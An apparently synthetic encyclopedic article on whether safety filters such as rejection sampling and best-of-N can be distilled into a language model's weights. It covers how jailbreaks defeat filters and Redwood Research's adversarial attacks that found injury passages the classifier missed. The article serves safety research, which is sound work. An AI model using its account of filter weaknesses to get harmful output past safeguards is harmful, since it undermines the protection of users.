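# Whether a safety filter's protection survives being distilled into a language model's weights

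## Safety filters and the proposal to train them into the model

A safety filter is a classifier or scorer that scores a language model's finished answers at run time. Depending on the score, the system either returns the answer to the user or draws another one from the model. Filtering can reduce harmful output considerably without changing the model, but it requires extra computation on every request. Researchers have therefore proposed training the model to imitate its own filtered output, in the hope that a single answer from the trained model will be as safe as one that has passed the filter. It is uncertain whether this will work, especially for harmful answers so rare that they never appear during training and for those that a user deliberately tries to provoke.

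A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and draws one accordingly. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so for a fixed prompt the model defines a probability distribution over answers. Write a(y) for the probability that the base model, which has no filter applied or trained in, gives the answer y. The harmful mass p is the sum of a(y) over all harmful answers, and it varies widely between prompts. For a soup recipe request, p is close to 0. A jailbreak, which is a prompt written to extract an answer the model was trained to withhold, can bring p close to 1.

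### What filtering does to the distribution

The simplest way to use a filter is rejection sampling: draw answers from the base model until the filter accepts one, and return that one. Let b(y) be 1 if the filter accepts y and 0 if it does not. As Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, set out, the returned answers then follow the filtered distribution

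g(y) = a(y)b(y) / Z, where Z is the sum of a(y)b(y) over all answers.

Z is also the acceptance rate, the share of the base model's answers that the filter accepts. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities of the accepted answers add up to 1 without changing their ratios. For example, if the base model gives three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the filter rejects the last, Z is 0.9 and the other two probabilities rise to two thirds and one third.

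The usual measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(q || p) is the average, over answers y drawn from q, of log(q(y)/p(y)), and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Kim and colleagues show that among all distributions that give only accepted answers, g has the smallest divergence from the base model, and that this divergence equals −log Z. A filter that accepts half of the base model's answers therefore moves the output by 0.69 nats. The sampler needs 1/Z draws on average, so when the base model rarely satisfies the filter, the procedure still yields exactly g but may take a very long time.

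Many scorers return a grade instead of a verdict, and for these the common method is best-of-N: draw N answers and return the one with the highest score r(y). To find the resulting distribution, let Q(s) be the probability that a single draw from the base model scores s or less. The best of N draws scores s or less only if all N of them do, which happens with probability Q(s)^N. Differentiating gives the density that *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) states for continuous scores:

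N · Q(r(y))^(N−1) · a(y).

The base model's probability for each answer is thus scaled by a multiplier that depends only on the answer's rank. With N = 16, the top-ranked answer becomes 16 times as likely. The multiplier is about 0.0005 at the median and reaches 1 near the 83rd percentile, so answers ranked below that point become less likely. This continuous formula is an approximation, because real models have a finite list of possible answers. *BOND* (2024) derives the exact expression, which replaces the factor N with a term that depends on the answer and approaches N when the model is unlikely to draw the same answer twice.

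Unlike rejection sampling, best-of-N also changes the relative probabilities of the harmless answers, because it favours those with the highest scores. The resulting drift from the base model is modest. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL divergence from the base model is at most log N − (N−1)/N, which earlier work had taken as the exact value. For N = 16, this bound is 1.84 nats.

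### How much harm a perfect filter leaves

Suppose now that the scorer gives only two grades, 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one, and that it never makes a mistake. Most draws will tie, and the continuous formula no longer applies. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) gives the multiplier for this case, with ties broken at random:

(F^N − G^N) / (F − G),

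where F is the probability that a draw scores no higher than y, and G the probability that it scores strictly lower. For a harmful answer nothing scores lower, so G = 0 and F = p. The multiplier is p^(N−1), it is the same for every harmful answer, and the total harmful mass falls from p to p · p^(N−1) = p^N. One can see this without any algebra: if even one of the N draws is safe, the scorer prefers it, so a harmful answer gets through only when all N draws are harmful. Beirami and colleagues use the same case as a toy example, with two equally likely outcomes, and find that the worse one survives with probability 1/2^N.

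Best-of-N looks very strong on ordinary prompts because the harmful share of returned answers is p^N. With N = 16, that share is 10^−32 at p = 0.01, too small to observe, and still only about 1 in 65,000 at p = 0.5. But best-of-N helps little when p is close to 1. If a jailbreak raises p to 0.9, about 19% of returned answers are harmful (0.9^16), and at p = 0.99 the figure is 85%. Harmful answers get through even though the filter in this example makes no errors, because all 16 draws are harmful. Getting the harmful share below 1% at p = 0.9 would take 44 draws.

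Rejection sampling with the same perfect filter never returns a harmful answer, whatever p is, as long as it can keep drawing. It needs 1/(1−p) draws on average, which is 10 at p = 0.9 and 100 at p = 0.99. In practice, systems limit the number of draws, so much depends on what they do when they reach the limit. In an early run-time filter, described in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) drew up to four continuations of a text and returned the first one that a toxicity classifier scored below 0.01. If all four failed, the system returned the one with the lowest score, as best-of-4 sampling would.

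As expected, filtering reduced toxicity by the smallest proportion on toxic prompts, where the base model was most likely to produce toxic text. They measured how often at least one of 25 continuations scored as toxic on Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier separate from the one in the filter. Filtering lowered this figure from 0.16 to 0.01 without a prompt, from 0.44 to 0.05 on inoffensive prompts, and from 0.87 to 0.31 on toxic prompts. These results cannot directly test the p^N formula, because some of the remaining toxicity must reflect disagreement between the two classifiers.

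### How much harm a fallible filter leaves

No filter in use is perfect. Two numbers describe its errors: the miss rate m, the share of harmful answers that it wrongly accepts, and the false rejection rate f, the share of safe answers that it wrongly rejects. In one draw, the probability of a harmful answer that the filter accepts is pm, and the probability of a safe answer that it accepts is (1−p)(1−f). Rejection sampling returns one or the other, so the harmful share of what it returns is

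pm / (pm + (1−p)(1−f)).

The expression is simpler in terms of odds. Before filtering, the odds of a harmful answer are p to 1−p, and the filter multiplies them by m/(1−f). For m = 0.001 and f = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.002, so the filter divides the odds of harm by 500 on every prompt. Because this factor is constant, an attacker can cancel it by raising the odds 500-fold.

| Harmful mass p before filtering | Left by best-of-16, perfect filter | Left by rejection sampling, m = 0.001 and f = 0.5 | Average draws for rejection sampling |
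|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10^−32 | 0.002% | 2 |
| 0.025 | 2 × 10^−26 | 0.005% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.0015% | 0.2% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 1.8% | 20 |
| 0.99 | 85% | 17% | 167 |

About one in 20,000 of the answers the filter lets through is harmful when p is 0.025, but this rises to one in 57 when p is 0.9, even though the filter's accuracy is unchanged. This calculation favours the filter by holding m fixed. A jailbreak may well steer the model towards harmful answers that the filter has trouble recognising. If m rises to 0.01 on such a prompt, the harmful share at p = 0.9 goes from 1.8% to 15%.

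False rejections mostly just add draws when rejection sampling is unlimited, but under a fixed budget they can make the system less safe. With p = 0.9 and a budget of 16 draws, the same fallible filter rejects every draw in 43% of cases, and about 95% of the answers it rejects are harmful. If the system then returns one of the rejected answers at random, about 42% of all returned answers are harmful, more than twice the figure for the perfect filter. If it declines to answer after 16 rejections, the figure drops to about 1%.

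False rejections also affect some kinds of text more than others. Welbl and colleagues point out that toxicity classifiers tend to flag text that mentions particular groups and text in African-American English, and that a language model may acquire the same biases when developers apply such a classifier to it. A high f therefore reduces usefulness in ways that an average over all prompts hides.

### Why put the filter into the weights

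The main argument for training the filter into the model is that it saves computation. Best-of-16 generates sixteen answers for every one it delivers, for as long as the service runs. *Faster WIND* (2024) gives the computation needed to draw N samples as the reason for distilling best-of-N. Dai and Du (2026) make the general point in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that fine-tuning does the inference computation once, during training, instead of repeating it for every input.

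Filtering at run time can also delay replies. Best-of-N can draw its samples in parallel, but rejection sampling may have to wait for one answer to fail before starting the next. A filter that judges finished answers also prevents the system from showing a reply while the model is still writing it. Training the protection into the weights also keeps it in openly released models, where whoever downloads the weights can leave out a run-time filter because it is a separate program. A determined user can still erode the trained protection by further training.

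Distillation means training a model to reproduce the output of another system. Here that system is the base model together with its filter, the target is the filtered distribution, and the model in training, usually a copy of the base model, is the student. Training needs some measure of how far the student s still is from the target g. KL divergence is not symmetric, so it supplies two such measures:

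- Forward KL, KL(g || s), is an average over the target's answers. It is large when the target often gives answers to which the student assigns little probability. Minimising it makes the student spread out over everything the target produces, and researchers call it mode-covering for that reason.
- Reverse KL, KL(s || g), is an average over the student's own answers, and it is large when the student often gives answers that the target avoids. Researchers call it mode-seeking, because a student can keep it fairly low by staying with a few kinds of answer that the target likes and dropping the rest.

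If the target answers awkward requests with a variety of careful replies, including a stock refusal, and the student always gives that refusal, forward KL penalises the student heavily for the replies it has lost. Reverse KL penalises it much less, because the refusal is one of the target's replies. If the student instead keeps all the careful replies but occasionally adds a harmful one, reverse KL penalises it heavily and forward KL much less.

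Under either measure, the student can still produce text that the filter would reject. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a filter that rejects any text containing the token "bad". Suppose a developer samples a large set of texts from the base model, deletes those with the forbidden token and fine-tunes on the rest. The student will use the token less often but can still use it, because the softmax, the function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities, never gives exactly zero after ordinary fine-tuning. Any answer that was possible for the base model remains possible for the student. Setting the token's probability to zero at every step and rescaling the other probabilities would enforce the rule, but the resulting distribution generally differs from g.

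Kim and colleagues prove, on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, that for some base models and filters that are quick to compute, no equally quick token-by-token model has exactly the distribution g. In their construction, the base model writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and the filter checks the solution. Checking is easy, but a student that matched g would have to avoid writing any puzzle that has no solution, which requires determining in advance which puzzles those are. This worst-case result rules out a general guarantee that enough training will close the gap, but it leaves open how close a student can come when the filter is an ordinary safety classifier.

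### Redwood Research's two steps

Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, posed the problem in this form in 2021. Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *Redwood Research’s current project*, described a plan to change a language model fine-tuned on fiction so that it would never continue a story by describing an injury. The change was supposed to reduce quality very little, so that human judges comparing a filtered continuation with an unfiltered one would prefer the filtered one about half the time. Injuries in stories stood in for behaviour that a future system must never show, and that can be checked for reliably, but only with a check that is too slow or expensive to run on every output.

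In step 1, Redwood would train a classifier to predict whether a person would say that someone gets hurt in a continuation, then sample continuations until the classifier rated one safe enough. Step 2 was to distil this cautious policy into a single generator with the same safety property, probably by reinforcement learning with the classifier providing the reward. Shlegeris's motive was competitiveness, since repeatedly running a generator and a classifier might be too expensive to compete with rivals that don't. He also expected step 2 to be far easier to measure, because labelling an output with a classifier is much cheaper than having a human label it. However, if the classifier sets the standard, an injury it fails to detect will also count as a success for the distilled generator.

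In the same post, Shlegeris made the point about high harmful mass in everyday terms. He remarked that if the classifier has rejected 99 continuations of a prompt and accepts the hundredth, there is perhaps an unusually high chance that it is wrong about that one. He suggested making the classifier stricter with each rejection. In the notation above, a long run of rejections is evidence that p is large, and lowering m in response partly compensates for that.

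Redwood carried out step 1 and published the results, but set step 2 aside because the team thought it would mainly save computation. The generator in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) had 2.7 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on fan fiction, and added one sentence to each three-sentence excerpt. The classifier had 304 million parameters. Its first training set had 166,210 excerpts with continuations, which the team selected to include more injuries than usual and contractors labelled. To count as an injury, harm had to be at least serious enough to leave a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted.

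The team then put the classifier through adversarial training, which means searching for cases that a model gets wrong and training on them. There were three rounds:

- Contractors wrote injurious passages by hand that the classifier scored as safe, which yielded 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3 paraphrased such passages, and the team kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier, for another 12,514.
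- Contractors rewrote passages with a software tool that highlighted the words with most influence on the score and offered substitutes ranked by how far they would lower it. This added 4,904.

To turn the classifier into a filter, Ziegler and colleagues looked for the strictest threshold that raters would barely notice. They settled on about 0.2%, and the filter discarded any continuation with a higher injury score. On randomly chosen excerpts, it rejected about a quarter of the non-injurious continuations. During rejection sampling it rejected 50 to 60% of proposals, as one would expect when difficult excerpts account for most of the draws. Yet raters preferred the filtered continuation in a little over 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the reliability they reached to being able to reject so many continuations with so little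 loss, and they leave open whether other kinds of text generation allow this to the same degree. A story can nearly always continue without anyone getting hurt, but a request for exact technical information may have fewer harmless substitutes.

On a fresh test set of 100,033 continuations, 2.4% described an injury. The classifier from before adversarial training and the final classifier each missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious ones. A simple count over the test set slightly misestimates how often an injury remains after rejection sampling, which is the rate that matters to a user. Excerpts on which the filter rejects nearly everything contribute few accepted continuations to the count, although in use each of them would still receive an answer. Ziegler and colleagues therefore drew 100 further continuations for each of these excerpts, estimated its acceptance rate, and weighted the excerpts accordingly.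 The estimated failure rate was 0.0030% for the first classifier and 0.0022% for the final one. Even without adversarial training, filtering thus reduced injurious output roughly 800-fold. Putting the first classifier's measured error rates into the formula for a fallible filter gives 0.0028%, close to the estimated 0.0030%.

Each of these estimates is based on two missed injuries. The 95% intervals run from zero to 0.0070% and from zero to 0.0056%, and the team thought even these were probably too narrow, because the sample could have missed a few rare but heavily weighted failures. The estimates show no sign that adversarial training made the filter better or worse on ordinary excerpts.

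The training did have a measurable effect on deliberate search. With the rewriting tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find an injurious passage that the first classifier accepted, and 26 minutes for the final one. Without the tool, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes. The training therefore roughly doubled the time an attack took, but the average stayed under an hour. Failures were quite easy to find on purpose, even though they occurred by chance in only about one in 33,000 continuations. However, the contractors could edit the continuation as well as the excerpt, so they were finding texts that the classifier wrongly accepted, and such texts do harm only if the generator is at all likely to write them. In terms of the formula, the contractors showed that m can be high for particular texts, but they did not take p into account.

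In September 2022 the first author, Daniel Ziegler, reassessed the project in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). He conceded that the team had fallen well short of its aim, which was a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injurious continuation. He also conceded that an earlier blog post about the results had been too positive. Random sampling still turned up failures, and flagrant failures remained too. After the paper came out, a colleague used the rewriting tool for about 40 minutes to produce a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10%, below the threshold.

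The retrospective also casts doubt on the doubling of search times. At an ordinary cut-off of 50%, the classifier classified more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites as free of injury, though by the paper's count human labellers had found an injury in 67% of them. It had evidently learned little from the attacks. dmz suspected that much of the apparent gain arose because the classifier had learned to flag the style of the contractors' examples, and perhaps nothing else. Most of those examples were also borderline, because the contractors were told to lower the score as far as they could while keeping some injury in the text, and nobody had trained the classifier on blatant examples. He took the outcome as evidence that robustness is not easy to achieve, but as only weak evidence about what a better-run attempt might achieve.

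dmz also proposed changing the task to count only injuries that the continuation describes vividly, and making the end product a fine-tuned generator instead of a classifier. A small classifier can overlook an injury merely because it does not understand the sentence, and such failures are weak evidence about whether training can remove a behaviour that a model is fully capable of. A generator too weak to describe an injury would hardly ever fail, and one that did fail would be doing something it was capable of, and so could presumably learn to avoid.

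## How a best-of-N filter is transferred into the weights

Redwood's retrospective proposed a fine-tuned generator as the end product but left open how to train one. The main methods come from several papers published in 2024, which aimed to match the quality of best-of-N answers while generating only one answer. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) still describes the same aim. In these papers the scorer measures general quality, and the experiments concern film reviews, summaries and chat. The same mathematics applies to a safety filter if it is treated as a scorer with only two possible scores, although some of the methods handle such a scorer badly.

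### Why a filter is an awkward teacher

When a developer distils a large language model into a smaller one, the large model supplies a probability for every possible next token at every position. A 300-token answer gives the smaller model 300 complete distributions to match. A safety filter reads the finished answer and returns one number. If it rejects the answer because of a single sentence, that number doesn't identify the sentence.

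The filtered distribution g does have next-token probabilities, but they are very expensive to compute. Let V(x) be the probability that the base model, continuing from the partial answer x, ends up with an answer the filter accepts. The definition of g then gives, for the next token t,

g(t | x) = a(t | x) · V(x followed by t) / V(x).

Filtering scales the base model's probability for each token by the factor by which that token changes V, the chance of acceptance. Computing V exactly requires summing over every possible continuation. Estimating it with 100 sampled continuations for each of 20 plausible tokens at 300 positions would take 600,000 continuations for one answer. Kim and colleagues' worst-case proof also relies on the difficulty of computing V, which is above zero for one of their puzzles only if the puzzle has a solution.

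Best-of-N needs finished answers to choose from, but a live voice dialogue system has to start speaking before its answer is complete. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) gives this as one reason to distil best-of-N into the generator. The methods below all learn from whole answers, which avoids computing V.

### Fine-tuning on the accepted answers

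The simplest method is to collect answers by rejection sampling or best-of-N and train the student on them by ordinary next-token prediction. The loss is the average of −log s(y) over those answers. *BOND* points out that its gradient is the same as that of the forward KL divergence. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible student, the loss is therefore lowest when the student exactly matches the distribution that produced the training answers. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Meta used repeated rounds of this kind of training for its Llama 2 models.

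The student is never trained on a rejected answer. Rejected answers become less likely only because probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the probability of accepted answers lowers the probability of others. Which answers become less likely depends on how the network generalises. If the filter rejects one answer in a thousand on some prompt, the accepted answers are almost indistinguishable from an unfiltered sample of the base model's output, and the student can learn very little about the filter from them.

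The method did poorly in tests. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* applied it to the open model Pythia-2.8B, using the best of eight answers, and found only a marginal improvement over the base model. Amini and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 with N between 10 and 600, and their student models drifted too far from the base model for the reward they gained. Both teams scored answers on a graded scale, so the student had to learn fine differences in quality. A filter that removes one distinct kind of answer might be easier to imitate, but neither team tested one.

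### Adding the worst answer: BoNBoN

Best-of-n discards n−1 answers for each one it keeps. BoNBoN, the method proposed in the paper of that name, also makes use of the lowest-scoring one. For each prompt it draws n answers from the base model, takes the best and the worst, and measures how much further apart the student has moved them than the base model had them. The loss is

[log(s(best)/s(worst)) − log(a(best)/a(worst)) − c]², with c = (n−1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)).

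The constant c is the average gap under the exact best-of-n distribution, so the developer has no strength parameter to tune. The value of c is 1 nat for n = 2 and about 18 nats for n = 8.

This loss constrains only the ratio of the two probabilities. A student can satisfy it by making both answers less likely, as long as the worst one's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability then goes to other answers, which tended to be very long in the experiments. This would be a serious flaw in a safety application, because the scorer has never judged these answers. BoNBoN therefore adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the best answer, weighted so that the two losses contribute about equally.

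The main experiments used Pythia-2.8B on two tasks: summarising Reddit posts, and answering single-turn prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. An off-the-shelf reward model ranked the training answers and judged the results. BoNBoN came closer to best-of-n than either fine-tuning on the best answers or the contrastive loss did alone. Rival methods with similar win rates against the base model changed its style much more, in some cases nearly doubling the average answer length. Some of the dialogue prompts ask for offensive or harmful content, and in one published example the BoNBoN model declines to list dirty words. However, the reported win rate mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, and there is no separate count of harmful answers.

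If the safety score had only two grades, the constant c would be wrong for most pairs. At p = 0.01, eight draws include a harmful answer about 8% of the time. In the other 92% of cases, the "best" and "worst" answers are both safe, and training the student to separate them by 18 nats would teach it an arbitrary preference. A developer would have to drop the tied pairs or use a score with finer grades.

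*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes* addresses the shortage of bad examples by scoring the model's turns in real dialogues and sampling alternatives to the lowest-scoring ones from the same generator. It then pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates and trains on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a loss that raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. This makes failures common in the training data even when they are rare in use, but each kind of failure must have occurred at least once in the recorded dialogues.

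### Letting the student write the answers: vBoN

BoNBoN and fine-tuning on accepted answers both train the student on text that the base model generated. In variational best-of-N (vBoN), Amini and colleagues instead have the student generate the answers and train it to minimise the reverse KL divergence from the best-of-N distribution.

Before training, the developer draws M answers per prompt from the base model and scores them. These give an estimate of F(r(y)), the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than y. During training, the student writes one answer to each prompt, the scorer grades it, and the program looks up the corresponding F. A reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the student. The exact objective contains a sum of N terms for each answer. Keeping only the largest part of it gives a simpler lower bound to maximise:

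(N−1) · average of log F(r(y)) − KL(s || a),

where the average is over the student's own answers. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of (N−1) · log F(r(y)) and a penalty for moving away from the base model. In the sentiment experiment, students trained on the bound did about as well as those trained on the exact objective. N is only a number in the formula, so raising it requires no further samples.

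The best possible answer has F = 1 and earns a reward of 0, and every other answer earns a negative reward. Because of the logarithm, falling from the 2nd percentile to the 1st lowers the reward as much as falling from the top to the median. This suits a safety filter because it pushes a model to avoid bad answers more than to find excellent ones, as *BOND* notes about its nearly identical reward.

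Amini and colleagues tested vBoN in two experiments, neither of which measured safety. The first used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as scorer and N up to 512. Half of the runs with the best trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence from the base model were vBoN runs. In the second experiment, Pythia-2.8B summarised Reddit posts with N = 100, and a larger reward model not used in training evaluated the summaries. Best-of-N itself did best at every sampling temperature, and vBoN came closest to it. The summarisers had trained only on posts about relationships but mostly did as well on other subjects, which is some evidence that they generalise, though only to similar prompts.

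### vBoN with a safe/unsafe score

With the perfect two-grade scorer from the previous section, a harmful answer has F = p and reward (N−1) · log p, while a safe answer has F = 1 and reward 0. The student that maximises the bound weights each answer by a(y) times the exponential of its reward. Each harmful answer therefore has weight a(y) · p^(N−1), and the harmful answers together have weight p^N, as in best-of-N.

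Dividing the weights by their sum gives probabilities. The safe answers together have weight 1−p, so the harmful share is p^N / (p^N + 1 − p), which is approximately p^N for small p. But at p = 0.9 and N = 16, the harmful weight is 0.185 and the safe weight is only 0.1, so the harmful share is 65%, compared with 19% under best-of-16 itself. The gap comes from the correction terms that the bound drops. True best-of-N makes each safe answer (1−p^N)/(1−p) times as likely, about eightfold here, whereas the bound leaves its weight unchanged. *BOND* reports that this correction made no significant difference in practice. That is unsurprising with a graded scorer, because when ties are rare the correction is close to N for nearly every answer that matters and cancels out when the weights are divided by their sum. With a two-grade scorer on a jailbreak prompt, however, the correction makes a large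 difference.

Amini and colleagues instead define F as the share of answers that score strictly lower. Every harmful answer would then have F = 0, and log F would be minus infinity. They suggest breaking ties with a fixed order, such as alphabetical. The probability of a harmful answer under best-of-N still falls to p^N, but the order also ranks tied safe answers, so the student learns to produce those late in the alphabet more often.

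### What M samples cannot rank

These calculations assume that F is known. In practice it is estimated as a count divided by M, the number of sampled answers, and the sample will usually miss harm much rarer than 1/M. With M = 200, the number Amini and colleagues used for summaries, the chance that the sample contains any harmful answer is 87% at p = 0.01, 18% at p = 0.001 and 0.2% at p = 0.00001. When it contains none, the estimate of F for a harmful answer is zero and its logarithm is undefined, so the program has to substitute a floor, such as 1/M.

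This floor does little damage with a two-grade filter. If the student writes the harmful answer when N = 16, the reward is 15 · log(1/200), or about −79 nats, which is already a prohibitive penalty. The floor does more damage with a graded scorer. An insult might rank in the lowest thousandth of the base model's answers, and working instructions for a poison in the lowest millionth. If both score below all 200 samples, they receive the same reward, so training doesn't discourage the second more than the first.

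Sampling error also matters when harm is common, because F is raised to a power. *BOND* gives this as one reason to avoid a large N. With 16 samples per prompt, as in its summarisation experiments, counting 10 harmful answers would be quite ordinary when the true share is half. At N = 16, that error makes the harmful answers' weight 28 times too high.

Amini and colleagues checked how many samples they needed by comparing estimates from smaller samples with estimates from 600. Their test measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution curves. With 250 samples, it found no difference on any of 5,000 prompts. But leaving out a tail with probability 0.001 moves the cumulative curve by only 0.001, which the test would be unlikely to detect. The check therefore supports using 250 samples for typical answers but provides little evidence that 250 are enough for the rarest ones.

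One possible way around the limit is to fit a curve to the estimates, as Amini and colleagues did for summaries. Their smooth exponential curve for log F gives a finite value even to a score below every sample, but that value depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and a filter with only two grades has no range of scores over which to extend one. Another possible way is to learn F. *BOND* describes a language model trained to predict, from the prompt and the answer, how likely a fresh answer from the base model is to score no higher. Because the model learns across prompts, it could in principle estimate probabilities far below 1/M. On news summaries with N = 8, it worked about as well as direct sampling, but the evaluation used 32 samples per prompt, so it could not show whether the model was accurate at very low probabilities.

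### Both divergences and a moving anchor: BOND

BOND, developed at Google DeepMind, combines fine-tuning on the best answers with on-policy training. It minimises the Jeffreys divergence, which in the generalised form used here is a weighted average of the two KL divergences:

J = (1−w) · KL(g || s) + w · KL(s || g),

where g is now the best-of-N distribution and w lies between 0 and 1. The first part is the fine-tuning loss on best-of-N answers from the base model. The second is reinforcement learning on the student's own answers, with a reward based on their estimated rank, much as in vBoN.

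*BOND* tested the mixture on XSum, a collection of news articles to summarise, using the language model T5 and a reward model that checks whether the article supports the summary. N was 4, 8 or 16. A student trained with w = 0.5 was close to the best-of-N distribution on both divergences, whereas a student trained on only one did worse on the other. The mixture also raised the students' answers in the reward ranking about as much as pure reverse KL did, while pure forward KL raised them less.

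The other main idea is to reach a large N through repeated small steps. Best-of-2 applied to a best-of-2 distribution is the same as best-of-4, so four rounds amount to best-of-16. BOND starts with a copy of the base model as an anchor, distils the anchor's best-of-2 distribution into a student, then moves the anchor to the student's current weights and repeats. On XSum, rewards kept rising under this procedure but levelled off when N was fixed. Both methods gave essentially the same reward at a given distance from the base model.

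With a perfect two-grade filter, four exact rounds would take the harmful mass from p to p², p⁴, p⁸ and finally p¹⁶. Each later round also squares any error factor left by the round before. If the student ends the first round at 2p² instead of p², the final harmful mass is 256 times too high, even if the other three rounds are exact. Each round also makes harmful answers rarer in the anchor's samples, so later rounds have fewer of them to learn from.

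The practical version, J-BOND, estimates as little as possible. For each prompt, it draws one answer from the student and two from the anchor, then fine-tunes the student on the better of the anchor's two. The student's own answer gets a reward of −log 16, or −2.77, if it scores below both of the anchor's, and 0 otherwise. *BOND* sets this value so that the expected reward is right for an answer of median rank.

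The cap on the penalty limits how much it can reduce harmful answers. A harmful answer is penalized only if both of the anchor's answers are safe, which happens with probability (1−p)², where p is the anchor's chance of giving a harmful answer. On ordinary prompts both are nearly always safe, but the penalty never exceeds 2.77 nats, however rare the harm. If the anchor were fixed, the reverse KL part would make rare harmful answers at most 16 times less likely, whereas exact best-of-2 would reduce a one-in-a-million chance of harm to one in a trillion. On a jailbreak prompt with p = 0.9, both anchor answers are safe only 1% of the time, so the expected penalty is 0.03 nats. The fine-tuning part contributes more there, since the better of two answers is safe 19% of the time, compared with 10% for a single answer. Further reductions depend on how the anchor moves. J-BOND updates the anchor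 at every step to a running average of the student's weights, which kept the student closer to the base model for the same reward than periodic jumps did.

The main test of J-BOND used Google's Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters as chat assistants. On the 7-billion-parameter model, J-BOND earned more reward for a given KL divergence than REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, did at any of four penalty strengths. Google also used J-BOND to train the released Gemma 1.1 models, and *BOND* reports that the 7-billion-parameter version outperformed Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct on safety and instruction following. This is the closest any of the 2024 papers comes to a safety result, but it compares two companies' models, which differ in much besides this training method, and it includes no run-time filter to compare with the trained model's protection.

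### Faster iteration: WIND

Repeated distillation takes a lot of compute because every round needs new samples. Dai and Du note that one round makes the student only as good as best-of-N sampling from the base model, and that improving it further means repeating the process until it converges. They describe an alternative that keeps best-of-N at run time and trains the model specifically to generate candidates for it.

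*Faster WIND* shows that, without a penalty for leaving the base model, repeated rounds of best-of-N distillation converge to a model that no other model beats more than half the time. Its method, WIND (short for win rate dominance), approximates that model with less computation and without best-of-N. At each step, it draws two answers per prompt from the current student and compares them. It then uses a squared loss to move the student's log-probability for an answer towards a mixture of the current student's and the base model's values, plus a bonus if the answer won.

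The bonus is now proportional to the win rate itself instead of its logarithm. If the filter has two grades and ties count as half a win, a safe answer's win rate exceeds a harmful one's by exactly one half, whatever p is. Apart from the pull back towards the base model, each step therefore divides the odds of harm by the same factor on every prompt. This removes the stronger pressure that vBoN puts on rare harm.

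The experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran three rounds of 20,000 prompts. After the third round, WIND scored 77.2% on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and a variant of J-BOND scored 76.1%. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of ten, WIND scored 8.20 and the J-BOND variant 7.78. WIND also ran faster. None of the benchmarks measured safety.

### Using the classifier as the reward

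The last method, which Redwood had in mind for its second step, does not aim at best-of-N at all. The student writes an answer, the classifier scores it, and reinforcement learning maximises

average of r(y) − β · KL(s || a),

where β sets how strongly the objective holds the student to the base model. The optimal student gives each answer a probability proportional to a(y) · exp(r(y)/β). If r is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, training at its optimum divides the odds of a rejected answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the proportions among accepted answers unchanged. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the distribution that rejection sampling produces.

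Unlike the best-of-N reward, this reward needs no estimate of rank, so it does not depend on M. The penalty for a rejected answer is the same whether the answer is common or extremely rare. The table shows the harmful share that would remain with a perfect filter if training reached its optimum.

| Harmful mass p of the base model | Best-of-16 | vBoN's lower bound, N = 16 | Classifier as reward, β = 0.1 |
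|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10^−32 | 10^−32 | 5 × 10^−7 |
| 0.5 | 0.0015% | 0.003% | 0.005% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 65% | 0.04% |
| 0.99 | 85% | 99% | 0.4% |

The classifier reward is much weaker than best-of-16 on ordinary prompts, where the difference hardly matters, and much stronger where the base model is likely to cause harm. Best-of-16 can shift the output distribution by at most 1.84 nats, but removing all harm takes 4.6 nats when the base model's probability of harm is p = 0.99. A student that imitated best-of-16 perfectly would have the same limit. The classifier reward's advantage depends on β, and at β = 1 it reduces the odds of harm by a factor of only 2.7. The advantage also assumes that the student reaches its optimum on the given prompt, and training can bring it near the optimum only on prompts like those it was trained on.

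If the classifier wrongly accepts a harmful answer, that answer's odds relative to the accepted safe answers stay the same, however small β is. If the reward is the classifier's estimated probability of safety instead of its accept-or-reject verdict, the answers with the highest estimates gain most, including any harmful ones among them.

Amini and colleagues included this method in their sentiment experiment, using PPO with the classifier's probability of a positive review as the reward. PPO produced 33% of the runs with the best trade-off between average reward and KL divergence, and vBoN produced 50%. When they measured win rate instead of average reward, PPO's share fell to 4% and vBoN's stayed at 50%. A safety developer would care more about the rate of very bad answers, which can stay the same while average reward and win rate both improve.

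## What forward KL training keeps of the filter

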